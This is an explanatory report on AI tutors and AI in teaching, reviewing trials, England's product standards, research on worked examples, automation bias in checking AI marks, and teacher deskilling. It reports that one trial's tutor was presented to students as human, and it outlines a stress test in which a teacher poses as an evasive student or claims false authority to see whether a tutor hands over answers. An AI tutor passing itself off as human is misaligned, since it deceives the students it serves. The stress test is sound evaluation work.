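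The students with Khanmigo gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The estimated gain for students who took part for a full year was 0.14 SD. Practice on Khan Academy without the AI tutor has produced similar gains, so the tutor may have added little or nothing.

Nearly all the students (96%) tried Khanmigo at least once. But the typical student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and asked for its help in only 17% of the sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The rest were mostly one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Khan Academy's leaders have called the tutor "a non-event" for most students, and in 2026 they redesigned it to start automatically during practice.

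The programme costs about $15 per student a year, while human tutoring can cost several thousand dollars. A head teacher should still ask what the AI adds, because practice software without it might achieve as much.

Younger children may use a tutor even less. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) covers two trials of an AI reading platform in American elementary schools. Nearly half of the children assigned to work alone never used it, despite having time set aside for it, and those who did averaged two to five minutes a week. Adding an adult to encourage them raised weekly use by one to four minutes but did not improve their reading.

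Students in the Eedi trial kept talking to their tutor, but the platform opened the chat for them and, according to Oreopoulos and Low, presented the tutor as human. Schools probably shouldn't present an AI tutor as human to get the same engagement.

More open tutoring methods may help. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, a mathematics tutor offered to 6,000 middle school students in Arizona. Teachers chose the problems, and students could talk aloud, in Spanish if they preferred, to a cartoon of their own teacher. Half the students solved at least two problems a week, a high rate for this kind of software. They scored 0.11 SD higher on the state's year-end test than similar students who used it less, but this may be because more motivated students used the tutor more.

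Fitting the tutor to the course may also help. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, randomly assigned 2,440 secondary students to different chatbots or none. A chatbot tailored to the curriculum raised the share who finished the module by 9.7 percentage points, while a generic one lowered it by 5.0 points. The tailored chatbot had a small effect on test scores (0.06 SD).

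### The Maryland trial

The University of Maryland tested its own AI assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses in autumn 2025. It covered 2,379 undergraduates in subjects from English to biology. The assistant used course materials selected by the instructor to answer questions.

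The researchers compared sections of the same course and found that final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had the assistant, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to below about 64% of it. Participation in the course's online discussions, quizzes and assignments was 0.90 SD lower. Across all the courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, but the evidence was weaker. Grades fell more than twice as much for students who were the first in their family to attend university as for other students.

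Bartanen (2026), an education professor, argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that the assistant can hardly have caused this, because only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the whole loss had fallen on the users, each would have lost about 2 SD even on the smaller estimate (0.29 ÷ 0.15), which is not believable for a tool that many of them opened once. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, a statement for its staff, adds that grades and participation were also lower among students who had access but never used the assistant.

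Most of the gap must therefore come from something other than the students' conversations with the assistant. Instructors who introduced an official assistant may have taught differently, or their students may have taken it as permission to use any chatbot. The gap may also be due to chance, because randomly assigning 30 instructors is much less reliable than randomly assigning 2,379 students when one strict marker or dull lecturer affects a whole class. A later version of the paper, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, is more accurately titled *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, since the trial varied only access.

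The trial provides little evidence about restricted tutors. The assistant gave direct answers unless an instructor switched it to a tutoring mode, and only two instructors had that mode on at the end of the term. Students asked for information, explanations or solutions in about 74% of their requests, and for feedback on their own work in 0.7%.

The university now advises instructors to use the assistant as a structured supplement to the course. A more specific lesson for schools is that if a product gives answers by default, most teachers will leave it that way.

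### England's standard on cognitive development

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) sets out product safety standards for AI in England's schools. The standards are mainly for suppliers, though the rules on evidence and governance also matter to anyone buying software. The section on cognitive development, added in January 2026, is the most directly relevant to how an AI tutor should behave.

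The Department for Education expects products not to give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. They should ask the student for a first step or an explanation before helping, start with hints and gradually add detail, and show a full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt". Switching to a mode that gives solutions more freely should take some effort or need a teacher's approval.

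Products should also detect and report cognitive offloading, so that teachers can see which students are asking the software to do their work. The department's examples include clicking a button to reveal a solution, pasting text into an answer box and using an option such as "complete this for me".

The expectations on attempts and hints resemble the design of the Turkish tutor and fit the research on recall and effort, but none of these trials tested the full set of expectations. It is also hard for software to judge whether an attempt is genuine, since a student can enter "5" for every answer.

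### What worked examples do for beginners

The default ban on complete worked examples conflicts with the research on worked examples that John Sweller began. In 1985, Sweller and Graham Cooper had some students study solved algebra problems while others solved the same kind of problem themselves. Those who had studied the solutions later solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes, but had no such advantage on different kinds of problems. Sweller argued that beginners who search for a method use up the attention they need to notice how it works, and that a solved problem spares them the search.

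Christina Barbieri and colleagues pooled 55 studies in 2023 and found that worked examples improved performance in mathematics by 0.48 SD on average. But Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and others found that worked examples lose their advantage as students gain skill, and can become less effective than solving problems, because capable students gain little from reading steps they could have worked out themselves.

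A student who has just met equations with brackets may therefore learn more from three solved equations than from a series of hints on one that she can't start. The Department for Education allows exceptions in specific cases, such as reviewing prior knowledge. The research suggests making the exception when the material is new instead. Under the department's definition, a beginner who clicks to see a worked example would also be reported to her teacher as offloading her thinking.

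Defenders of the department's rule can point to research on "productive failure", in which students attempt a problem before anyone teaches them the method. Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur's 2021 review of 53 studies found that this order improved understanding and transfer by 0.36 SD compared with teaching first. But in productive failure, a teacher then uses what the students tried to explain the method in full, which is different from giving them only hints after an attempt.

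They can also say that the teacher will already have shown worked examples in class, so the software only needs to handle practice. That is a fair defence for most lessons, but it doesn't hold for students who were absent or didn't follow, and they are the most likely to need the tutor.

AI can write worked solutions that are good enough to teach from. Pardos and Bhandari's 2024 study, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people mathematics problems with different kinds of help or none. Those who got ChatGPT's worked solutions improved by 17%, and those who got no help improved by about 2%. The gains from ChatGPT's help did not differ significantly from the gains from help written by human tutors.

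The trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison of hints and solutions. More than 6,000 middle school students in Tennessee practised mathematics on a platform called NUMI. After a mistake, some got an AI tutor that walked them through the problem without giving the answer, and others got a worked solution. Some students in each group also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before they could move on.

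Students with the AI tutor worked more slowly and finished fewer questions, but they were more likely to get the next one right after a mistake. Among students who had to get three in a row right, those with the tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher on the first skill they had practised when tested a week later, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The three-in-a-row rule had no clear effect on the later test without the tutor. According to FutureEd, the researchers' explanation is that students can skim a written solution and move on without finding out what went wrong, while the tutor slows them down.

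The NUMI trial tested solutions shown after a mistake, not examples studied before a first try, so it doesn't overturn the older research. Teachers can combine the two by changing the tutor's setting as students learn.

| Where the student is | Tutor setting | Before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Has just met the topic | Complete worked examples, then examples with the last steps missing | One similar problem alone |
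| Can start a problem but makes mistakes | An attempt first, then one hint at a time | Three correct answers in a row without hints |
| Usually gets it right | No tutor | A short unaided quiz, repeated some weeks later |

A product that works this way can still meet the department's standard if a teacher has to approve the first setting. Schools should ask suppliers whether teachers can change the setting for one topic or one student, because students in a class rarely progress at the same pace.

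### Reports on offloading, and the other chatbot

A teacher who can see that a student asked the AI tutor for nine full solutions in ten minutes can speak to him the same day, months before an exam would reveal the problem. The Chinese students' exam scores fell for about six months while their homework marks rose, and a record of such requests could have warned their teachers.

The reports will also contain mistakes. A student who drafts a paragraph elsewhere and pastes it in looks the same as one who pastes from ChatGPT, and some disabled students rely on software that fills in text for them. The reports won't flag a student who reads an answer on his phone and types it in. Teachers should ask students about high figures and should not take low ones as proof of effort.

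A strict tutor may also drive students to unrestricted chatbots. If it refuses to give an answer during homework, the student can get one from another chatbot in seconds, and the school's report will show a fall in offloading even though the student has only switched tools. Students in the Turkish trial practised in supervised sessions and couldn't easily do this, so their results don't show how well a restricted tutor would work as homework help. At Shapiro and Lindemann's university, students already have Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini, and many also use ChatGPT.

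Schools can use the tutor only in lessons, on devices that block other chatbots. Or they can give students a reason to choose it at home by grading a short unaided quiz on the tutor's problems instead of the practice itself, as with other homework.

The department's separate standard on emotional development also affects engagement. Under it, suppliers should avoid avatars and characters that suggest a person, except for short tasks such as practising a language. The talking cartoon teacher that seems to have drawn students to Goblins would probably break that rule. The department is reasonable to worry about children becoming attached to software, but schools that follow its advice may have to accept that fewer students will want to use the tutor.

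### Trying it before buying it

A teacher can learn a lot about an AI tutor in an hour by acting like a student who wants to avoid the work. She can type "I don't know" five times, enter random numbers, paste in a whole worksheet, upload a photograph of one, and claim to be the head of mathematics. If the tutor gives the answer each time, it is little different from an unrestricted chatbot. She should also make an honest mistake and see whether the hint addresses it, then solve the problem correctly and see whether the tutor lets her move on. The Eedi tutors' edits suggest that many AI tutors will fail this last check.

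The supplier should be able to show that students who used the tutor did better on a test taken without help than students who spent the same time on ordinary practice. If its best evidence is higher practice scores or satisfied students, the school has no reason yet to expect more learning. The school may still have good reason, based on the Turkish evidence, to prefer the tutor to the unrestricted chatbot its students would otherwise use.

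Once the tutor is in use, the school should first check how often students open it after a mistake. In Tennessee, the tutor was one click away during compulsory lessons, but most students did not open it. Teachers can change this more easily than the software can, by requiring any student who gets two questions wrong to work through the next one with the tutor and then explain the step they got wrong.

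## Deciding which teaching tasks to hand to AI

Schools can hand many teaching tasks to AI, including giving hints, filling in forms, making worksheets, marking and writing letters home. Handing over all of the marking or planning is usually a mistake, because each mixes routine work with judgement. For example, a teacher who marks 30 tests on electricity may find that a third of the class thinks a bulb uses up the current, and can reteach that point in a later lesson.

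### What each task involves

| Task | What AI can do now | Judgement it takes | What a mistake can cost the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | Fill in forms, summarise meetings, draft letters home | Little for a form, much more for a letter about a child | Usually nothing, but a wrong medical note can be dangerous |
| Making materials | Write quizzes, slides and texts at several reading levels in minutes | Whether the questions match what the class was taught | Some confusion, or a wrong fact if nobody notices |
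| Planning lessons | Draft one lesson or a whole term to fit a curriculum | What this class knows and where it will get stuck | A wasted lesson, or a gap under later topics |
| Explaining | Explain most school topics, in many languages, as often as a student asks | Which example will help, and whether a nod means understanding | A misconception, or a student who stops asking |
| Marking | Score short answers and essays, including photographed handwriting | For essays, how good an argument is | A wrong grade, and perhaps a lost place on a course |
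| Giving feedback | Comment on a draft within seconds | Which fault to raise now, and what this student will act on | Wasted revision, or lost confidence |
| Judging behaviour | Log incidents and flag patterns, such as repeated lateness | What the student meant, and what is happening at home | An unfair punishment, or a missed sign of abuse |
| Deciding what a student does next | Choose the next question, or recommend a group or course | Whether the student is bored, stuck or ill | One dull question, or years in too low a set |

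The harm from a mistake can vary as much within one kind of teaching task as between different kinds. A marking error matters much more on a final exam than on a weekly vocabulary quiz, and putting a student in the wrong mathematics ability group matters much more than giving her the wrong fraction problem.

### What teachers already hand over

The tasks teachers hand to AI are mostly preparation. In the OECD's 2024 international survey of teachers, TALIS, an average of 36% of lower secondary teachers said they had used AI in their work in the past year, according to the OECD. National figures ranged from 14% in France to about 75% in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. *Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, gives the average as 41%.

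According to the OECD's *Teaching for today's world*, 68% of teachers who used AI had used it to learn about or summarise a topic, and 64% to produce lesson plans or activities. Only 26% had used it to assess or mark work, and 25% to review data on students' participation or performance. Across 22 EU countries, 39% of users had used it to adjust the difficulty of materials, and 31% to write feedback or messages to parents (Euronews, 2025).

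Three-quarters of the non-users in TALIS said they lacked the knowledge or skills to teach with AI, and about half thought teachers should not use it at all. Use has since grown, though unevenly. Illingworth's *The Hour AI Gave Back, and Who Took It* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of 1,033 British teachers, which found that about 80% used AI regularly, double the share a year earlier. Tes' *Teachers' use of AI soars* (2026) reports that teachers' enthusiasm was nevertheless fading.

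*Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026), a report for the polling company Gallup, found that 59% of school educators in the United States used AI tools last year. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) found that use there had held steady over the past year. The British and American polls asked different questions, so the gap between their figures (80% and 59%) may be smaller than it looks. *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (Gaines, 2026) reports a poll in which many American teachers used AI to save time, but a majority worried that it made learning to think for themselves harder for students.

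### How much time AI saves

The best measurement of time saved dates from 2024, when ChatGPT was much weaker than it is now. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 259 science teachers of 11- to 13-year-olds in 68 English schools. According to the Education Endowment Foundation, the charity that commissioned the trial, 34 schools were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT with a guide to using it well. The other schools agreed not to use generative AI to prepare science lessons for that age group.

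In the last five weeks of the ten-week trial, teachers with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing these lessons and the others spent 81.5, a difference of 25.3 minutes, or 31%. That percentage applies only to planning one subject for two year groups, and 25 minutes is less than 1% of a 50-hour working week. A teacher who used ChatGPT for every class would probably save more. The teachers logged their own time and knew which group they were in, so the figure is less reliable than an independent measurement would be.

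Teachers' estimates are far higher. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, American teachers who used AI at least weekly thought it saved them 5.9 hours a week, about 14 times the saving in the English trial. Some of the gap reflects a real difference in time saved, because the estimate covers all their work and comes from regular users. But people can badly misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

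AI may save teachers more time on administration than on planning. Education International notes that 52% of teachers say too much administrative work is a significant source of stress, compared with 45% for classroom discipline and 31% for having too many lessons. Teachers in OECD countries spend an average of just under three hours a week on administration, and those in Korea spend more than six. Halving three hours would save 90 minutes a week, over three times the saving in the English trial, but no trial has confirmed this calculation. Education International's article counts telling parents about their child's progress as administration, but writing to parents can take as much judgement as marking.

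Saving time with AI does not necessarily shorten a teacher's working week. Of the British teachers who used AI, 51% said it had reduced their workload, but only 35% worked fewer hours, while 55% worked the same hours and 4% worked more. Since 80% of British teachers used AI, about 28% of all British teachers work less because of it (0.80 × 0.35). Kenney (2026), in *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*, also reports that one in ten said AI had increased their workload. Bett, a trade show for education technology, published the poll, so the poll's disappointing figures on hours deserve more trust than its headline figure on use.

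Teachers in the English trial typically spent the time they saved on other planning or teaching tasks, or used it to reduce their workload. Among American teachers who used AI, 64% told Gallup that it had freed time for the parts of the job that matter most to them. Teachers can use the saved time well without working shorter hours. If a school wants shorter hours, its leaders have to drop some work, or at least not add more because planning is faster, such as by asking for three versions of every worksheet.

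### Whether AI plans, marks and comments well

In the English trial, an expert panel reviewed a sample of lesson resources without knowing which group had produced them, and found no evidence of a difference in quality. The finding is reassuring but limited, because the teachers used ChatGPT for only one or two activities in a lesson, most often to write questions or find ideas, and the panel did not test what students learned.

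Plans written entirely by AI have done worse. In 2024, Torrey Trust and Robert Maloy of the University of Massachusetts Amherst had chatbots write about 300 civics lessons for 13- and 14-year-olds. About nine in ten of the activities asked only for lower-level thinking, such as recalling facts. The researchers used plain requests and older models, so a teacher today would get a better plan if she thought to ask for a debate.

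Researchers judge AI marking by how often it agrees with trained markers, who also disagree with each other. Owen Henkel and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on short answers in school science and history. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, GPT-4's agreement with the human markers was 0.70, and the human markers' agreement with one another was 0.75. A teacher could reasonably let an AI of that standard mark a weekly quiz.

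Essays are harder for AI to mark. Tamara Tate and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT's marks with those of trained markers on about 1,800 essays by American students, using a six-point scale. In the best batch, ChatGPT came within one point of the human mark 89% of the time but matched it exactly only about 40% of the time, while two human markers matched each other about 50% of the time. Coming within one point is also easy when most essays deserve a middling mark, because even a useless program that gave every essay a 3 would be within one point on every essay worth 2, 3 or 4. Newer models probably agree with humans more closely, but good average agreement can still hide marks that are too low for one group of students.

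Whether to hand feedback to AI depends largely on what students would get otherwise. Jacob Steiss and colleagues (2024) compared comments by ChatGPT and by trained educators on the same 200 essays. The educators, who had time to do the job properly, gave better comments on four of five criteria, by modest margins. Jennifer Meyer and colleagues (2024) compared AI feedback with no feedback for 459 German students writing in English. Those who received the feedback revised their texts better, by 0.19 SD, and felt more motivated. Neither study shows whether students wrote better essays on their own a month later.

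### AI that advises the teacher

AI can also help with teaching by advising the person teaching. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook* (2026), a review of research on generative AI in schools, draws on a trial of Tutor CoPilot, a tool from Stanford University. The trial involved 900 tutors and 1,800 students from underserved American communities, who worked on mathematics through an online chat. When a student made a mistake, tutors with the tool could request suggested replies, such as a guiding question or a simpler example, and then send, edit or ignore them.

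Students whose tutors had Tutor CoPilot were 4 percentage points more likely to pass the topic they were working on. The gain was 7 to 9 points for students of less experienced or lower-rated tutors, and small for students of the best tutors. Tutors with the tool asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year, far less than most training. However, passing a topic just taught is a short-term result, and experienced, qualified teachers should expect less benefit, since the gains shrank with tutors' experience.

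In an earlier trial, Dorottya Demszky and colleagues gave volunteer instructors on an online programming course private, automated feedback on transcripts of their own lessons. The feedback showed how often they had built on something a student said, and they went on to do so about 13% more. Few teachers get this information, because nobody has time to observe their lessons and count.

Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, describes a later, less encouraging trial. It was one of the first randomised trials of AI in teaching, and it found that AI can undermine learning. Students felt less motivated and rated the AI-assisted classes as less interesting, less enjoyable and less important. An expert panel reading worksheets would not detect this loss of motivation and interest. A school that starts using AI for lesson preparation should therefore ask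 its students about the lessons, as well as its teachers about their workload.

### Why "a teacher reviews it" can fail

Under most school policies on AI marking or planning, a teacher is supposed to check the output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, weakens that safeguard. A teacher who sees a fluent comment and a plausible mark tends to look for reasons to agree with them.

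The clearest evidence that people follow AI's mistakes comes from medicine. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review of research, much of it from aviation, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Knowing that AI makes mistakes is therefore not enough to keep teachers from following them. In TALIS, 66% of teachers already believed that AI makes incorrect or inappropriate recommendations.

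An invented example shows how time adds to the problem. A teacher has 30 essays to mark, which would take her five hours at ten minutes each. AI marks them all and gets six badly wrong. She can spend one minute glancing at each essay and its AI mark, or six minutes reading the essay and deciding on her own mark before she looks at the AI's. Suppose the quick check catches two of the six wrong marks and the careful one catches five.

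| | Quick check | Careful check |
|---|---|---|
| Time per essay | 1 minute | 6 minutes |
| Time for the class | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
| Time saved | 4½ hours | 2 hours |
| Wrong marks caught | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Students who get a wrong mark | 4 | 1 |

A quick check and a slower one both satisfy a policy requiring a teacher to review every mark. If the school advertised the software as saving four hours a class, it has in effect chosen the quick check.

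The careful check takes an extra two and a half hours and catches three more wrong marks, or 50 minutes for each. If the software improves and gets only one essay in 30 wrong, the extra time will catch half a wrong mark on average. Each one caught will then take five hours, as long as marking the whole class by hand. Teachers will sensibly stop checking carefully, and the student with the one wrong mark is unlikely to be noticed. Better software means fewer wrong marks in total, but it makes human review a weaker protection against the ones that remain.

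A head of department can check whether review is working by occasionally slipping three wrong marks into a batch, after telling staff this will happen, and counting how many are corrected. Approval rates can't show this. In the British LearnLM trial, human tutors sent about three-quarters of the AI's drafts almost unchanged, which could mean that the drafts were good or that the tutors were busy.

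A teacher can also mark ten of the 30 essays herself, chosen at random, before she sees the AI's marks. If six of the AI's 30 marks are wrong, there is about a 7% chance that her sample will include none of them. The check takes 100 minutes, and she can use the results to decide whether to trust the AI's other marks or mark the remaining essays by hand. It does not correct wrong marks outside her sample, so it suits practice essays better than final grades.

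### Replacing, supporting and extending teachers' work

The OECD's *Outlook* sorts uses of AI in teaching into replacement, complementarity and augmentation, a distinction drawn from a chapter by Mutlu Cukurova of University College London. *Towards Synergistic Teacher-AI Interactions with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Cukurova, Suraworachet and colleagues, 2025) defines the terms by how much the AI does and how much control the teacher keeps.

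In replacement, AI carries out a task with little or no oversight, such as marking a quiz and recording the scores. In complementarity, AI does less and the teacher stays in charge. For example, the AI might report that eight students are stuck on the same step, and the teacher decides what to do. In augmentation, the teacher and the AI both do a lot. For example, a teacher drafts a plan, the AI criticises it, the teacher rejects some of the criticism, and both revise the plan.

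The OECD advises caution about replacement because students may lose contact with their teachers. It prefers complementarity and considers augmentation the most effective. Cukurova and colleagues go further and want AI that challenges a teacher's instructions. They argue that a system that learns only from the teacher's corrections cannot become better than the teacher. That is plausible, but there is little evidence for this ranking of the three approaches. Tutor CoPilot offers suggestions for a tutor to choose from, which is closer to complementarity than to a debate, and it mostly benefited weaker tutors. Arguing with AI over every lesson plan would also use up much of the time that AI was meant to save.

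The categories describe how people use a tool, so a school can't tell from the supplier's description which one will apply. A marking assistant sold as augmentation becomes replacement when a tired teacher spends only one minute on each essay. The ranking also leaves out how serious a mistake would be. Replacement is sensible for filling in an order form for exercise books, because a mistake there does little harm.

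### A rule for sorting tasks

A school can hand a task to AI when a teacher can check the result in much less time than the task takes, and when doing the task would not teach the teacher anything useful about the students. Writing a ten-question quiz meets both conditions, because it might take fifteen minutes to write and two to check, and the teacher learns about the class from the students' answers. Most forms meet them too. Marking an essay meets neither, because a proper check means reading the essay, and reading it is how the teacher finds out what the student thinks.

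When a task is unsuitable for handing to AI, AI can still help after the teacher has made the judgement. She can decide on a mark and two points to raise, then have AI turn them into a clear comment or look for something she missed. The teacher should always judge first when a decision could affect a student for years, such as an exam grade, a course placement or an entry on a behaviour record. AI is particularly poorly suited to judging behaviour, since whoever checks its judgement usually needs to have been in the room.

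Feedback that students wouldn't otherwise get is a hard case. A teacher with 150 students can't comment on a paragraph from each of them every week. AI feedback fails the rule, but the alternative is no feedback, and in Meyer's study AI feedback was better than none. A poor comment on a practice paragraph also does little harm, since the student can ignore it. It makes sense to let AI comment on first drafts while the teacher reads the final ones, and to tell students which comments come from AI.

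Deciding what to hand to AI is harder for teachers working outside their subject. A biologist covering physics has more to gain from an AI lesson plan than a physicist does, but is less able to check it. The same is true of the many teachers who use AI to learn about a topic. New teachers have another reason to be careful, because they learn to teach partly by planning lessons. A department can have a specialist check one set of AI-assisted plans for everyone who teaches the topic. This takes the specialist a few hours, and colleagues don't have to judge the plans alone.

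Software that chooses what a student does next can do harm over a year even if each wrong choice wastes only a few minutes. A student who gets slightly easier problems whenever she hesitates may finish the year without seeing the hardest third of the course, although nobody decided that she should skip it. A teacher can let the software pick the questions, but set a minimum that every student must attempt and check every few weeks what each student has not yet seen.

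## Protecting teachers' skill, judgement and authority

When a school hands lesson planning to AI, its teachers get less practice at planning and may, over the years, become worse at it. Deskilling is the loss of a worker's skill, or of the need for it, when someone else takes over the work or breaks it into simple steps. The claim that teachers are being deskilled is older than AI, and it is as much about power at work as about skill.

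### The deskilling argument

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the American writer Harry Braverman, who had trained as a coppersmith, argued that industrial managers who followed the engineer Frederick Taylor split craft work into conception and execution. A craft worker had decided how to make something and then made it. Under the new system, planners in an office worked out each movement, and workers followed their instructions. Employers could then hire less skilled people for lower wages, and the workers understood too little of the whole process to dispute how it ran.

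In the early 1980s Michael Apple, an education professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, applied this to teaching. He looked at packaged courses that American schools were buying. Some supplied the aims, the materials, the teacher's words and the tests. Apple argued that teachers who used them stopped designing their own courses and became skilled at managing classes through other people's. He also thought managers could impose this control more easily because most teachers were women.

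Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows for a teacher with a unit on fractions:

1. Software plans the unit, so planning is no longer part of her job.
2. She delivers the lessons, perhaps with small changes.
3. After a few years without planning, she gets worse at it.
4. When she thinks her class needs two more days on equivalent fractions, she has no plan of her own to put forward, and her manager has a dashboard that says the class is ready to move on.

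The teacher's employer may then decide that someone cheaper could do the job. But the argument can fail at any step. The teacher may rewrite the plans, keep her skills through marking and answering questions, or spend the time she saves on something that builds other skills. Braverman's critics similarly argued that new machines in industry also created skilled jobs and that workers often resisted the planners.

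Interviews with 57 secondary teachers in Sweden and Australia suggest that generative AI can add to the planning a teacher does. Neil Selwyn, of Monash University in Australia, carried out the study with Marita Ljungqvist and Anders Sonesson. All the teachers had used the tools and felt confident with them. *The Hidden Cost of AI in Schools* (Mishra, 2025) reports that they spent a lot of effort checking, rewriting and discarding what the AI produced, because the tools had no information about their students or school. This work still required skill, but much of it was invisible. A manager who sees only the finished lesson may credit the software and conclude that a less skilled teacher could use it equally well.

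### Skill, discretion and jobs

Writers on deskilling often treat three losses as one, though a teacher can suffer any of them without the others.

| Loss | Example | Evidence among teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Skill, through lack of practice | A teacher who has stopped planning lessons gets worse at it | Interviews and small surveys, but no tests of teachers working unaided |
| Discretion, through imposed tools | A school makes a teacher group students as the software suggests | Documented cases, and surveys of teachers with standardised lessons |
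| Jobs or pay | A school hires a cheaper assistant to supervise the software | Little in ordinary schools, but a clear case in a private chain in Africa |

A teacher who chooses to plan with ChatGPT may lose practice but still decides what to teach. If she has to follow the software's student groupings, she loses discretion immediately, even while she still has her skill. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, cared about this difference. A National Education Policy Center newsletter quotes the researchers Logan, Nichols and Garcia, who say the Luddites asked of a machine "who controlled it, how it was deployed, and whose interests it served".

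The evidence that teachers are losing skill comes from their own accounts. Ahmed's *When AI teaches, what happens to teaching?* reports interviews with 23 high school teachers in five countries who regularly used AI tools. They were grateful for the time saved but said they thought less deeply about planning and about why students were struggling. One no longer felt tired but added, "I don't feel like I'm growing either". Newman, Cumming and Bungay, in *Autonomy and agency in the age of algorithms*, surveyed 45 teachers at three English schools, with more mixed results. About six said AI had strengthened their professional identity, about three said it had weakened it, and nine said it had made no difference. Other work is purely theoretical, such as Ambady and K. V.'s *Persona pedagogica in crisis* (2026), which argues that teachers are turning into "data custodians".

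No study appears to have given some teachers AI for a year and then compared how well they and other teachers plan a lesson and diagnose students' mistakes without it. The English trial of ChatGPT for lesson preparation lasted ten weeks and assessed materials that teachers had made with its help.

Loss of discretion is easier to document, because it is possible to check whether a school requires a tool. *Bargaining for the future*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers, one of the two largest US teachers' unions, describes a phonics course in St. Paul, Minnesota, where teachers have to give a spelling test and enter the results into an AI tool. The tool groups the students by their errors and suggests what to teach. One teacher objected that working this out was her job. A good grouping from the tool might still help her students, and she could learn by grouping them herself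 and comparing the results, but the district's rule gives her no reason to do so.

Teachers who have a choice may also defer to the software. Many of Ahmed's interviewees experienced automation bias as self-doubt when they disagreed with a dashboard.

Anna Traianou and colleagues' 2025 study *Are you on slide 8 yet*, commissioned by England's National Education Union, compared teachers who used standardised curricula with those who didn't. Teachers without them were more confident that they could teach well and interest their students. Standardised lessons may reduce teachers' confidence, or schools with many new or struggling teachers may be more likely to adopt them.

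There is little sign that teachers in ordinary schools have lost their jobs to AI, and many of these schools cannot fill the posts they have. Teachers still have some reason to worry. The St. Paul union began bargaining over AI after the district's head of human resources said she couldn't promise that it wouldn't lead to job losses.

### Doctors who worked with AI

A medical study comes closer to testing whether professionals lose skill after they start using AI. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it (summarised in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before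 and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The researchers did not assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned against blaming AI alone. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier. The patients also differed somewhat, though the researchers allowed for this, and Zhou points out that they did not report how long the doctors spent looking. According to the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, a search for direct evidence of deskilling in medicine found only this study.

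A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), suggests otherwise. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. These results are consistent with a fall of up to 24% in their odds of finding one, which is smaller than the 31% fall in the Polish study. The two studies are only roughly comparable because they counted different growths.

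Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when their unaided work got worse, while the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish doctors may have become less watchful without losing any ability. If teachers react in the same way, a teacher who uses AI with four classes may plan less carefully for the fifth but recover after a term without it. The comparison is loose, because spotting a polyp is a quick visual judgement with a right answer, while teachers learn to plan over years with much vaguer feedback.

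### What the teachers' organisations argue

Doucet (2026), in *Teaching, AI, and the Human Core of Education*, written for Education International, argues that AI moves teachers' effort from designing lessons to reviewing and repairing them. The time saved may be time teachers need to think and develop judgement. AI can also produce a plan that has the headings, standards and timings of a real lesson but no reasoning behind them. Teachers in badly funded schools have the least time to notice this, so Doucet expects poor plans to pile up there. His evidence for the change in teachers' work comes from what teachers told a Canadian union and doesn't measure their skill. The point about funding is still persuasive, because any teacher needs time to check a plan carefully.

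The Teacher Task Force, an international alliance hosted by UNESCO, warns in *Promoting and protecting teacher agency in the age of artificial intelligence* that teachers could lose essential skills if they outsource planning and feedback, that standard AI procedures could override their judgement, and that employers could use performance data to punish them. It accepts that AI can reduce workload and help overburdened teachers in poorly served areas keep teaching, but says the evidence for AI's benefits is weak.

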